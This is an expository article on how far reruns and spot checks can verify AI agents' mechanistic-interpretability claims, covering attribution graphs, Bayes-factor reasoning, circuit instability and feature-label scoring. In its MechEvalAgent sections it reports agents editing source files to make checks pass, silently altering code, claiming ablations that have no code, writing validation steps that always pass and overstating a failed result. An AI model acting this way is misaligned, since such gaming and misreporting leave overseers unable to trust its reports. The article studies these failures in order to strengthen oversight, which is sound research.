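# What remains unverified in a mechanism claim after partial checking

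## The parts of a mechanism claim and what a check can test

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. The field typically produces mechanism claims, which state that named internal parts of a model, connected in a stated way, produce a given behaviour. AI agents can now run the experiments and write the claim themselves. The overseer, who has to decide whether to rely on the claim, usually has much less time than the agent had and so checks it only partially. A partial check can be a rerun, which executes the agent's own code again on the same data and settings, or a spot check, which is a new experiment on a few of the claim's links or labels.

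Such a check is more useful for some parts of a mechanism claim than for others, and the claim has more parts than its one-sentence summary shows.

### Features, circuits and graphs

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one token at a time. Its attention layers move information between token positions, and its MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers use neurons to process the information at each position. The numbers these layers produce on a given text are called activations. A single neuron seldom represents a single concept. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) adopts the common explanation that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons.

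Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units in the activations that they treat as each standing for one concept. A person or a second language model writes a short description of the feature, called the feature label, after reading the texts on which the feature is most active and looking at the output tokens it promotes. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task.

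Features come from a transcoder, a sparse auxiliary network that researchers train to imitate a model's MLP layers. In the notation of *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), it takes the activations h that enter an MLP layer, computes z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), and predicts the layer's output as W_dec z + b_dec. The function f outputs no negative values, and training pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is one feature. Because z is much longer than h, often by a factor of 32 or more, separate concepts can occupy separate entries.

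Substituting transcoders for a model's MLP layers produces a replacement model, a more readable approximation in which researchers can trace how features affect each other. Ameisen and colleagues use a variant of the transcoder whose features read from one layer and write to all later ones. To study a particular prompt, they also add correction terms for the transcoder's errors and fix the attention patterns at the original model's values. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute that output through different steps.

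An attribution graph is a diagram, for one prompt, of how strongly features influence each other and the output. The edge from a source feature to a target feature has the weight A = a × w, where a is how active the source is and w is the strength of the connection. When the attention patterns and the other nonlinear parts are frozen, the edges into a feature add up to that feature's input, so the graph is a complete account of the frozen model. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, which typically keeps a tenth of its nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour it explains. They then group related features by hand into "supernodes", and the reader sees a diagram of six or seven boxes.

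Researchers intervene on a model by changing an internal activation and observing the effect on the output. Ablation removes the activation by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset. Patching replaces it with an activation from another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) explains patching with an example in three runs. The model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and then "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. Some researchers prefer patching because, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports, zeros and averages can push the model into states that no real text would produce.

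Activation patching can be used to find a hypothesis or to test one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls these the exploratory and confirmatory modes. In the exploratory mode, researchers patch different components, typically one at a time, to see which ones matter. In the confirmatory mode, they patch many at once to see whether the proposed circuit covers everything the task needs. An agent's report may contain either, and readers can't tell which from the word "patching" alone.

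### The Dallas example

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a set of case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight production model at the time. The introductory case study examines the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the sentence.

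In the attribution graph for this prompt, a group of features that the researchers labelled "Texas" receives input from "Dallas" features. Another group, "say a capital", receives input from features for the word "capital". Both groups feed a "say Austin" group and, through it, the output. The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They settled on the labels and groupings before measuring any effects.

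Each intervention set a group of features to a negative multiple of its original value, which is a strong form of ablation. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features lowered the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features lowered the activity of "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When "say a capital" itself was inhibited, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

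The researchers then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and obtained a graph of the same shape, with a "California" group where "Texas" had been. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in a much smaller open model, Gemma-2 2B, and reported the probabilities. Before the intervention, "Austin" had a probability of 0.441. Afterwards, "Sacramento" led with 0.303, and "Austin" was still third with 0.087. They intervened strongly, multiplying the Texas activations by −4 and setting the California features to ten times their original value, over layers 16 to 21.

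### Six assertions in one sentence

Suppose an AI agent had delivered this result and summarized it as "the model finds the capital by first working out the state". An overseer who relies on that sentence relies on several assertions that can be true or false separately.

| Assertion | In the Dallas case | Rerun | Spot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers are as reported | The swap really did put "Sacramento" first | Tests it directly | Tests it where it repeats a measurement |
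| The labels are right | The "Texas" features stand for Texas | Does not touch it | Tests the labels in the sample |
| The graph shows the model's own computation | Claude 3.5 Haiku itself goes through Texas | Repeats the agent's evidence, adds none | Tests the sampled links, if the intervention is in the original model |
| No other pathway matters | Without the Texas step there is no "Austin" | Does not touch it | Tests it only if designed to |
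| The claim holds on other prompts | Other cities and other wordings take the same route | Does not touch it | Covers the new prompts it includes |
| The claim holds in larger models | A frontier model takes the same route | Does not touch it | Does not touch it, unless run in such a model |

Lindsey and colleagues claim only part of what the table lists. They report a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the two-step one, and they present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, without guaranteeing anything about other contexts. But the overseer of an agent usually needs the claim for tasks such as predicting what the model will do on untried inputs or deciding whether a dangerous behaviour has been removed. The lower rows of the table matter more than the top one for these tasks.

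Published work seldom separates these assertions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers measure what changed after an intervention, but claim that the change points to one mechanism and no other. That inference requires assumptions. For activation patching, they list three: that the components under test account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. In a hand-picked sample of ten well-known papers, they found no section that set out such assumptions, though six papers discussed them in part. A larger audit of thirty papers found no such section either, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it provides little evidence about the full texts. Still, an agent that learned to write mechanism claims from this literature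 would have seen few examples that list their own assumptions.

The rerun column contains little because executing the same code on the same data catches only some errors. It can reveal an invented number, a missing file or a result that depended on a lucky random seed the agent did not fix, but not that "Texas" was the wrong word for a group of features, because the code does not output that word. If the agent's code includes the interventions, the rerun will reproduce them along with any flaws they had.

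A spot check can cover more rows, but only those it is designed to test. If an overseer tests the link from "Dallas" to "Texas" in the original model, the result is evidence about that link. It is evidence about the "Texas" label only if the test also includes texts where a wrong label would lead to a different prediction, and about other prompts only if the test uses some. To learn about other pathways, the overseer has to disable the named pathway and measure how much of the model's support for "Austin" remains, which is a separate experiment from confirming that the pathway exists.

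### When a passed check is evidence

A principle from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo makes these differences precise. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) holds that data that agree with a hypothesis are evidence for it only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have exposed it as false if it were false. A passed check therefore supports an assertion only if the check would probably have failed had the assertion been false.

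Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the version in odds, where the odds of an assertion are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a check that passes:

odds after = odds before × P(pass if true) / P(pass if false)

The check changes the overseer's confidence in the assertion only through the fraction. If the check is as likely to pass when the assertion is false as when it is true, the fraction is 1 and the overseer learns nothing from a pass.

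Suppose an overseer initially gives the agent's feature labels a 0.60 probability of being right (odds of 1.5). She reruns the code and gets the same numbers. Say the probability of this result is 0.98 if the labels are right and 0.95 if they are wrong. The two are close because code runs just as well under a bad label, and the small gap allows for an agent that was careless with labels being a little careless with code too. The successful rerun multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, which raises them from 1.5 to 1.55 and the probability from 0.60 to 0.607.

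Suppose instead that she runs a fresh test. She collects texts on which the features should be active and similar texts on which they should not, then checks whether the labels predict which is which. Right labels pass with probability 0.90 and wrong ones with probability 0.20. The ratio of these probabilities is 4.5, so after a pass the odds that the labels are right are 6.75, which is a probability of 0.87.

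The fresh test is more informative than the rerun, although right labels fail it more often, one time in ten against one in fifty. A single pass on the fresh test would shift an overseer's confidence as much as about 48 passes on independent tests as weak as the rerun, and running the same code 48 times does not provide independent tests. An overseer who judged checks by how reliably good work passes them would choose the rerun, even though it is the weaker test.

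If the rerun fails, the probability that the labels are right drops from 0.60 to about 0.38, a larger change than a passed rerun produces. But with these numbers the rerun fails only about 3% of the time. The fresh test fails 38% of the time, and a failure lowers the probability to about 0.16. The rerun is still worth doing because it takes little work and can catch gross faults, but passing it should not make anyone much more confident in the labels.

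The fraction is specific to one check and one assertion, so the same result can give a high value for one row of the table and a value near 1 for another. In the Dallas swap, "Sacramento" would have been a very unlikely answer if the "California" features had nothing to do with which state's capital comes out, so the swap is strong evidence that these features can steer the choice of state. It is weaker evidence that the model normally chooses the state that way, because a large enough injection might force the answer along a route that the model does not use on its own. It is hardly any evidence that no other pathway matters, because a second route from "Dallas" to "Austin" could exist and be overridden by the injected signal.

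*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a case from earlier work by Makelov and others in which patching changed the answer as predicted, but through a route that had been idle before the intervention. The patched direction had two components. One was correlated with the concept but disconnected from the output, and the other could affect the output but was ordinarily dormant. Patching passed a signal from the first to the second.

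Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence for labels and mechanisms separately. For a label, selected examples on which the feature is active are weak evidence, correct predictions on unseen examples are moderate, and success against deliberately confusing counterexamples is stronger. For a mechanism, a targeted intervention with the predicted effect is only moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires changes of meaning with predictable effects, controls for the transcoder's errors, and tests of alternative pathways. The Dallas inhibitions would be moderate on this scale. The swap partly meets the standard for stronger evidence, since replacing one state with another is a change of meaning with a predictable effect.

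### Estimating the chance of passing if false

P(pass if true) is usually easy to guess. The other probability is harder, and Mayo spends much of her article warning about it. Statisticians call the fraction in the formula a Bayes factor, and she argues that tests based on Bayes factors can rate the evidence for a claim as strong when little has been done to rule out the claim's flaws.

One problem is that a check may consider only some of the ways an assertion could be false. In an example Mayo discusses, seeing one white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the hypothesis that 90% are white comes out infinitely better by comparison. But one white swan is almost no evidence that the figure is 90% rather than 30% or 60%. An agent can produce the same effect by comparing its circuit with a random set of components. The circuit will easily outperform the random set, but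 this comparison leaves out plausible rivals, such as a larger circuit or one that shares half its parts with the proposed one. In the formula above, P(pass if false) has to average over all the ways the assertion could be false, weighted by how likely each is.

Selection is the other part. If an agent tries forty ways of grouping features and reports the one for which the swap works, it was likely to find a working swap whether or not the grouping means anything. Mayo objects that the Bayes factor is the same for a hypothesis fixed in advance and one constructed to fit the data. An overseer can answer much of this objection by estimating P(pass if false) for the whole procedure, including the search, but the formula doesn't require her to, and she may not know how many groupings the agent tried. It therefore also matters that Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before measuring the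 effects.

An experiment in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how far off an intuitive estimate can be. Models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then asked whether a model still uses the cue internally when it explains its answer afterwards. In one model, he found a direction in the activations that tracked the cue closely, and editing along it shifted the explanation's next token more than editing along a random direction of matched geometry. This held in all three random seeds, a result most readers would count as a pass.

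Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction in the same way, but with the cue labels scrambled so that it could carry no information about which option the cue had named. This direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the apparent sensitivity to the cue would have appeared even if there were none. The comparison with a random direction had a high chance of passing even if the claim was false, and a control aimed at that specific possibility was needed to show this. He concludes from the failed control only that the pathway he tested is "not established", which leaves open whether the models use the cue through another pathway.

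A stricter approach replaces the average over rival mechanisms with the worst case. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines D* as the information that each trial gives, under the best choice of trials, for telling the true mechanism apart from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If D* is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. If D* is positive, a test that is sure to certify the claim, and has a probability of at most α of certifying a false one, needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average.

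The clearest illustration is a pair of tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without. For any given input, both networks have the same output distribution at the delay when the output is read. Experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay do not change the odds between the two networks, no matter how many are run. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four trials to reach the same odds. In the terms used here, the input-output test has a fraction of exactly 1.

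He and colleagues also ran live audits on seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. The claims were narrow, for example that some set of at most k components is enough to carry the answer at a stated success rate. Such a claim specifies in advance what would make it false, so one can compute how strongly a pass supports it. The claim "The model finds the capital by first working out the state" doesn't specify this, so the overseer has to supply the alternatives herself, row by row.

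## What a rerun confirms and what it repeats

An overseer who checks an agent's claim usually starts with a rerun, because the agent has already written the code. She first restores the environment by installing the same software packages and loading the same model and data. Then she runs the code and compares its output with the numbers in the agent's report, allowing for small differences. Finally, she checks whether those numbers support the agent's conclusions. This last step needs no computing and is easy to skip once the numbers match.

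A rerun can expose invented numbers, missing files and unrecorded seeds. It can also expose an experiment that the agent described but never ran, since the code produces no number for it, or show that the reported numbers came from other data. But if the script patches the wrong layer, the rerun will do the same and give the same result.

### MechEvalAgent

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that checks interpretability research by running it, and measured how many faults it catches. They tested it on 30 research outputs. Ten were an AI research agent's attempts to replicate published results, ten were the same agent's investigations of open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm, and ten were code repositories that human researchers had released with their papers.

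MechEvalAgent works through a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The coherence questions cover, for example, whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code carries out every step of the plan, and whether the report includes error bars or significance tests. The reproducibility questions cover whether the code runs and computes what it is supposed to, and whether a fresh session of the model gets numbers within 5% of the original and draws the same conclusions. Bai and colleagues give this session the plan and the code but withhold the report so that the session cannot copy the expected answer. The generalizability questions cover whether the finding holds for at least one example in a new model or on new data.

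Three experts, all authors of the paper, answered the same questions, with one expert assigned to each output. They took 2.2 hours per output on average, ranging from 1.0 hour for the replications to 3.35 hours for the human-written repositories. MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for the agents' work and about an hour for the human-written repositories.

MechEvalAgent found at least one reproducibility failure in 93% of the outputs and at least one coherence failure in 80%. Many of the reproducibility failures were minor, since an agent's notebook often contains a block of code that crashes and a later block that fixes it. It is more telling that 11 of the 30 outputs failed the 5% test on their numbers, but only one failed the test on its conclusions. The conclusions may have been robust to small numerical changes. A model working from the same plan may also tend to interpret its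 results as the first agent did, which would make the agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

The human experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had not marked. One failure it missed was in a study of how models process instructions in several languages. The research agent had reported a support value of +0.13 for one neuron as if it applied to the whole task, but the value came from translation alone.

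Some of the 51 extra failures may not be problems the experts overlooked, because much of the disagreement between MechEvalAgent and the experts was about whether repeated code counts as redundant. MechEvalAgent also evaluated each output three times and recorded a failure if the output failed in any run, which raises the count.

These counts allow a rough estimate of how many failures both the experts and MechEvalAgent missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two separate catches, and the same method gives 87 × 118 / 67, or about 153 failures in total. The experts and MechEvalAgent together found 138, so both missed about 15. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that the two searches were independent, which is unlikely when subtle failures are hard for either to find. The estimate also covers only the kinds of failure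 on the checklist.

Bai and colleagues then tested how much of this depends on execution. The full system agreed with the human experts on 89.3% of coherence questions, 80.6% of reproducibility questions and 81.1% of generalizability questions. A version that could read only the final report agreed on 84.7%, 26.4% and 24.4%. A version that could read the code but not run it agreed on 57.2% of the reproducibility questions and 20.0% of the generalizability questions. Some of this drop follows from the design, because an evaluator that can't run the code can't confirm that it runs, and both restricted versions tended to answer "fail". Agreement on coherence fell only slightly with the report alone, so a careful reading of the report can do much of the work of checking whether the conclusions fit the results.

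### Two errors that the same code would repeat

One of the research agents had to find the components that let a model predict three-letter acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". It scored its circuit by a correlation based on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token, and reported 0.66. MechEvalAgent got 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three of its runs because a line of code computed the correlation on only the first 20 examples. The research agent had not mentioned this limit, and the human expert found no problem.

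A strict rerun would also have missed this, because the same line would have selected the same 20 examples and given 0.66 again. The discrepancy appeared because MechEvalAgent followed the research agent's written instructions rather than its code, and the instructions implied the full dataset. The correction raised the circuit's score, so the restriction looks like a shortcut rather than an attempt to inflate it. But the same line of code could just as easily hide a choice of 20 favourable examples.

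The other case concerns indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers usually score a circuit for this task by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The research agent's circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, so on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit. The agent still wrote that the result "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent recalled the published finding from its training data.

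Running this code again would return −4.2%, so a check that only compares the numbers would pass. An overseer would notice the error only if she read the conclusion next to the number. A study of unanswerable questions contained a similar contradiction, where ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

Tan (2025), in a talk on *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes an agent whose "validation" step only checked that the components of its circuit were on the list it had started from. That step will pass on every rerun, whatever the circuit does. Tan also found agents that claimed to have run ablations for which there was no code. A rerun can expose this if the overseer looks for missing outputs as well as confirming the ones that are there.

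An overseer who delegates the rerun to another agent also risks that the agent won't carry it out faithfully. In early trials, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to make a check pass, although its instructions forbade this. It also sometimes ran selected functions instead of the whole code, or changed its copy without reporting it. Bai and colleagues responded with stricter prompts, limits on file access, and version control to record file changes. They also found that the agent tended to avoid giving negative verdicts when a question was ambiguous.

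The generalizability results are the weakest part of the study. Some tests of transfer to a new model only checked whether its early layers had roughly the same function, which the human experts considered insufficient, so the low failure rate on generalizability (10% of outputs) means little. The agreement figures are also hard to interpret. Each output had only one human judge, so we don't know whether two experts would agree on 80% of the questions or 95%. As Tan says, nobody yet knows how to evaluate this kind of evaluator.

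### The settings a rerun inherits

Suppose the code has no mistakes and the agent describes it accurately. A rerun still repeats every choice that the agent made in setting up the experiment. For a circuit search on the IOI task, these include:

- the ablation type (zero, an average or a value from another prompt);
- the corruption, which is the way the agent alters a prompt to obtain replacement values, for example by using three unrelated names;
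- the metric, such as the logit difference or the share of correct answers;
- the threshold that an effect has to reach before a component enters the circuit;
- the prompts themselves.

Each of these choices has several defensible options. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical.

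Miller and colleagues then examined how much these differences matter. They took the published IOI circuit for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, and varied the faithfulness test without changing the circuit. The researchers who discovered the circuit had ablated the components outside it and found that it retained 87% of the model's logit difference. The score rose substantially when Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole components. It fell when they used values from another prompt instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero.

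Even the order of the arithmetic changed the faithfulness score. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit does so by 3 and by 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Taking a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit. Both are legitimate ways to report faithfulness, and a rerun will reproduce whichever one the agent used.

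The ablation type can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose workings are known because a program called Tracr compiled it from known instructions. The transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, which implies that the connection is not part of the circuit, but replacing it with zero implies that it is, because the model loses positional information it needs.

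For the IOI task, zero ablation would give a circuit that includes the components that make the model output a name, and mean ablation would give a circuit that picks the right name when the model is already going to output a name. So the claim "these components produce the behaviour" is incomplete unless the agent says which ablation it used.

### Variation in the circuits

Miller and colleagues mostly kept the circuit fixed and changed the test. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search for the circuit and measured how much the result varied. They first computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on each IOI prompt. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. Exact computation is slow, so most circuit searches use edge attribution patching, which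 estimates the effects from gradients. With this approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

One study drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. Averaged over three tasks and three models, the Jaccard overlap between two such circuits (the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either) was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 connections each with this overlap would share about 72. A rerun uses the agent's own prompts, so it can't reveal this variation. A method in *Certified Circuits* (2026) is designed to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset. This sampling noise is separate from any difference in the mechanism itself between prompt templates.

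Changing the search method could have a larger effect than changing the sample. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two variants of the search found IOI circuits of six and nine connections that shared only one connection. On a task where the model has to fill in a year later than the one in the prompt, two variants found circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared three. In both comparisons, the two circuits had almost the same error rate, so an overseer could not use their scores to choose between them.

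However, the IOI circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about 69% of prompts, and it isn't surprising that two circuits this poor differ. The circuits for the year task were better, with an error rate of about 20%, but they hardly overlapped either. All the searches used edge attribution patching or close relatives of it. Méloux and colleagues also note that they counted every connection equally, so the circuits might still share a stable core of important connections.

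*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) provides some evidence of such a core in attribution graphs. Parekh took graphs for short factual prompts, including some about capitals, and pruned each with nine combinations of thresholds. The average overlap between two pruned versions of the same graph was 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh chose combinations that would prune different parts of the graph, which lowers the overlap. The edges that survived all nine combinations still accounted for 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama.

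Parekh also patched the nodes of these surviving circuits on 20 prompts. This produced 57% of the effect of patching every node kept under at least one setting, whereas patching the same number of random nodes produced 20%. So the strongest edges in an agent's graph may depend fairly little on the choice of threshold, and the weaker ones much more. Parekh worked alone and with small models, but pruning an existing graph nine times took about 0.2 seconds, so an overseer could easily repeat this test on any graph an agent submits.

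### A grid of 15,840 specifications

An overseer who relies on a mechanism claim may not care if individual connections change, as long as the written explanation based on them stays the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often that explanation changes. The EU AI Act motivated the study because it requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same system would document the same explanation.

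The study uses GPT-2 small and the IOI task. Mahale listed seven kinds of choice and took every option from published code. Each combination of options is a specification. The full grid had 18,480 specifications, but one of the seven search methods crashed every time, leaving 15,840. Mahale pre-registered the study, fixing the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

A short program, not a language model, turned each circuit into a claim about its location (mostly in the early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). This makes nine possible claims. In 8,279 specifications no circuit met the threshold, and the other 7,561 produced a claim.

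Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications chosen at random lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that lead to claim c. Suppose ten analysts each choose their own settings, and five arrive at claim A, three at B and two at C. Of the 45 pairs of analysts, ten agree on A, three on B and one on C. The other 31 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%, even though half the analysts support the most common claim. The formula gives the same answer, 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90.

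In Mahale's grid, the flip rate was 73.2%. The maximum, about 89%, would require all nine claims to be equally common. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the second most common, a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5%. An agent could have reported either claim using code that ran without errors, and a rerun would have confirmed it.

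Agreeing on one setting in advance would not solve the problem. Mahale recalculated the flip rate for pairs of specifications that had one choice in common:

| Choice that both specifications share | Flip rate that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation type | 70.1% |
| Search method | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

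The last row matters for reruns because a cautious overseer might well change the seed, which determines which prompts enter the sample, and run the code again. In this grid, she would have learned almost nothing from that change about how far the claim depends on the other settings.

Much of the disagreement was about circuit size, which depends heavily on the threshold rule. When Mahale dropped size from the claim and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. This figure is fairer for an overseer who mainly wants to know where in the model the behaviour arises. It is still high for a question with three possible answers, but random circuits of equal size had a flip rate of 38.2% on the same question, which shows that the searches find something real.

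One objection is that the circuits might carry out the same computation despite their different structures, a pattern that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports. Mahale tested this by comparing which examples each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits agreed on 60% of examples, almost exactly what their accuracies would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

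This answers the objection less completely than Mahale suggests. As the circuits grew, their accuracy rose from 51% to 95%. A circuit that is right only about half the time may not implement any mechanism worth comparing, and about a third of the claims came from circuits of ten connections. Among the most accurate circuits, two versions of one mechanism that differed only in their rare mistakes would also have a kappa near zero. The wider problem is that several explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well, whatever the result of this test.

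The study is also limited by having one author, one task and one small model. Mahale has registered a replication on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared. The threshold rule discarded 52.3% of the specifications. It removed 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance the model loses without the circuit, and 77.9% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for about half of the surviving claims instead of a quarter. Another grid could give a quite different flip rate, so the 73.2% should not be applied to other tasks.

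### Rerunning with other settings

An overseer can make a rerun more informative by changing the settings. For example, she could list the defensible options before looking at any results, draw three combinations at random, and run the agent's search with each. If the agent's claim holds under 80% of the combinations, the lowest share that Mahale's criterion would accept, all three runs will agree with it about 51% of the time. If it holds under only 41%, as the most common claim did in his grid, all three will agree about 7% of the time. Three agreements would therefore multiply the odds that the claim holds under 80% of combinations rather than 41% by about 7, while three reruns with the original settings would not change those odds.

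The combinations have to come from the whole list, because if the overseer changes only the seed or moves the threshold slightly, the runs will tend to agree even when the claim is fragile. The agent shouldn't choose the combinations, since it may already know which ones give its preferred answer.

A disagreement doesn't prove that the agent was wrong. As the compiled transformer shows, two ablation types can give different circuits, each correct for a slightly different question. The overseer would then have to add the settings to the claim, for example "with mean ablation and the logit difference as the metric, the behaviour depends mainly on the late layers". She would also have to decide whether this narrower claim is still enough for her purpose.

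## Whether the feature labels are accurate

Rerunning the code can't test the feature labels, even with different settings, because the code refers to features only by number. To find out whether a label fits, the overseer has to compare it with the inputs that activate the feature and with the feature's effects.

### How language models write and score labels

Most labels come from an automated procedure. One language model writes the label from the texts on which the feature is most active, and another, the scorer, tests it. In simulation scoring, the scorer uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. In detection scoring, the scorer uses the label to predict which texts in a mixed set activate the feature.

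Studies of this procedure mostly use sparse autoencoders. These are close relatives of transcoders, but they reconstruct the activations they read instead of predicting an MLP layer's output. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, scored the labels of 1,000 randomly chosen features from one layer in four ways:

- Clarity: a language model writes new texts from the label, and the score measures whether they activate the feature more than random texts do.
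- Responsiveness: a language model rates existing texts for the concept in the label, and the score measures whether texts with the concept activate the feature more than texts without it.
- Purity: using the same ratings, the score measures whether the strongest activations occur only on texts with the concept.
- Faithfulness (here a property of a label, not of a circuit): the researchers change the feature's activation while the model writes, and measure how much more often the concept appears.

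Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2p − 1|, where p is the probability that a random text with the concept activates the feature more than a random text without it. A score of 0 means p is 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Faithfulness is (R_max − R_0)/(1 − R_0), where R_0 is the share of outputs that contain the concept when the feature is off and R_max is the largest share at any strength. If the concept appears in 5% of outputs with the feature off and 24% at the best strength, the score is 0.19/0.95, or 0.20.

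Puri and colleagues scored existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels, and new labels that they generated themselves. Both sets describe features of Gemma-2-2B, from a smaller and a larger autoencoder:

| Labels | Number of features in the autoencoder | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
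| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| New | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| New | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

A clarity of 0.43 means that in about 72% of comparisons, a text written to fit the label activates the feature more than a random text does. The new labels did better, although Puri and colleagues had used their own metrics to improve the prompts that produced those labels.

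Labels with high simulation scores did not always do well on the other measures. Among published labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the 10% with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. An average score can also be high for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe work by Heap and others in which, in several settings, features from untrained, randomly initialised models scored about as well as features from trained ones.

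### A high score on a rare feature

Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, and an overseer tests its label on equal numbers of active and inactive tokens. The label correctly fits 90% of the active tokens and wrongly fits 5% of the inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, is (90% + 95%)/2, or 92.5%.

In a million tokens of ordinary text, the feature is active on 1,000, and the label fits 900 of those. The label also fits 5% of the other 999,000 tokens, or 49,950. The feature is therefore active on only about 1.8% of the 50,850 tokens that the label fits.

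The label is true but much too general, and how much this matters depends on what the overseer uses it for. When she reads an attribution graph, she already knows the feature is active, and the label will fit the token about 90% of the time. If she uses the label to predict which texts will engage the mechanism, she will be wrong about 98% of the time.

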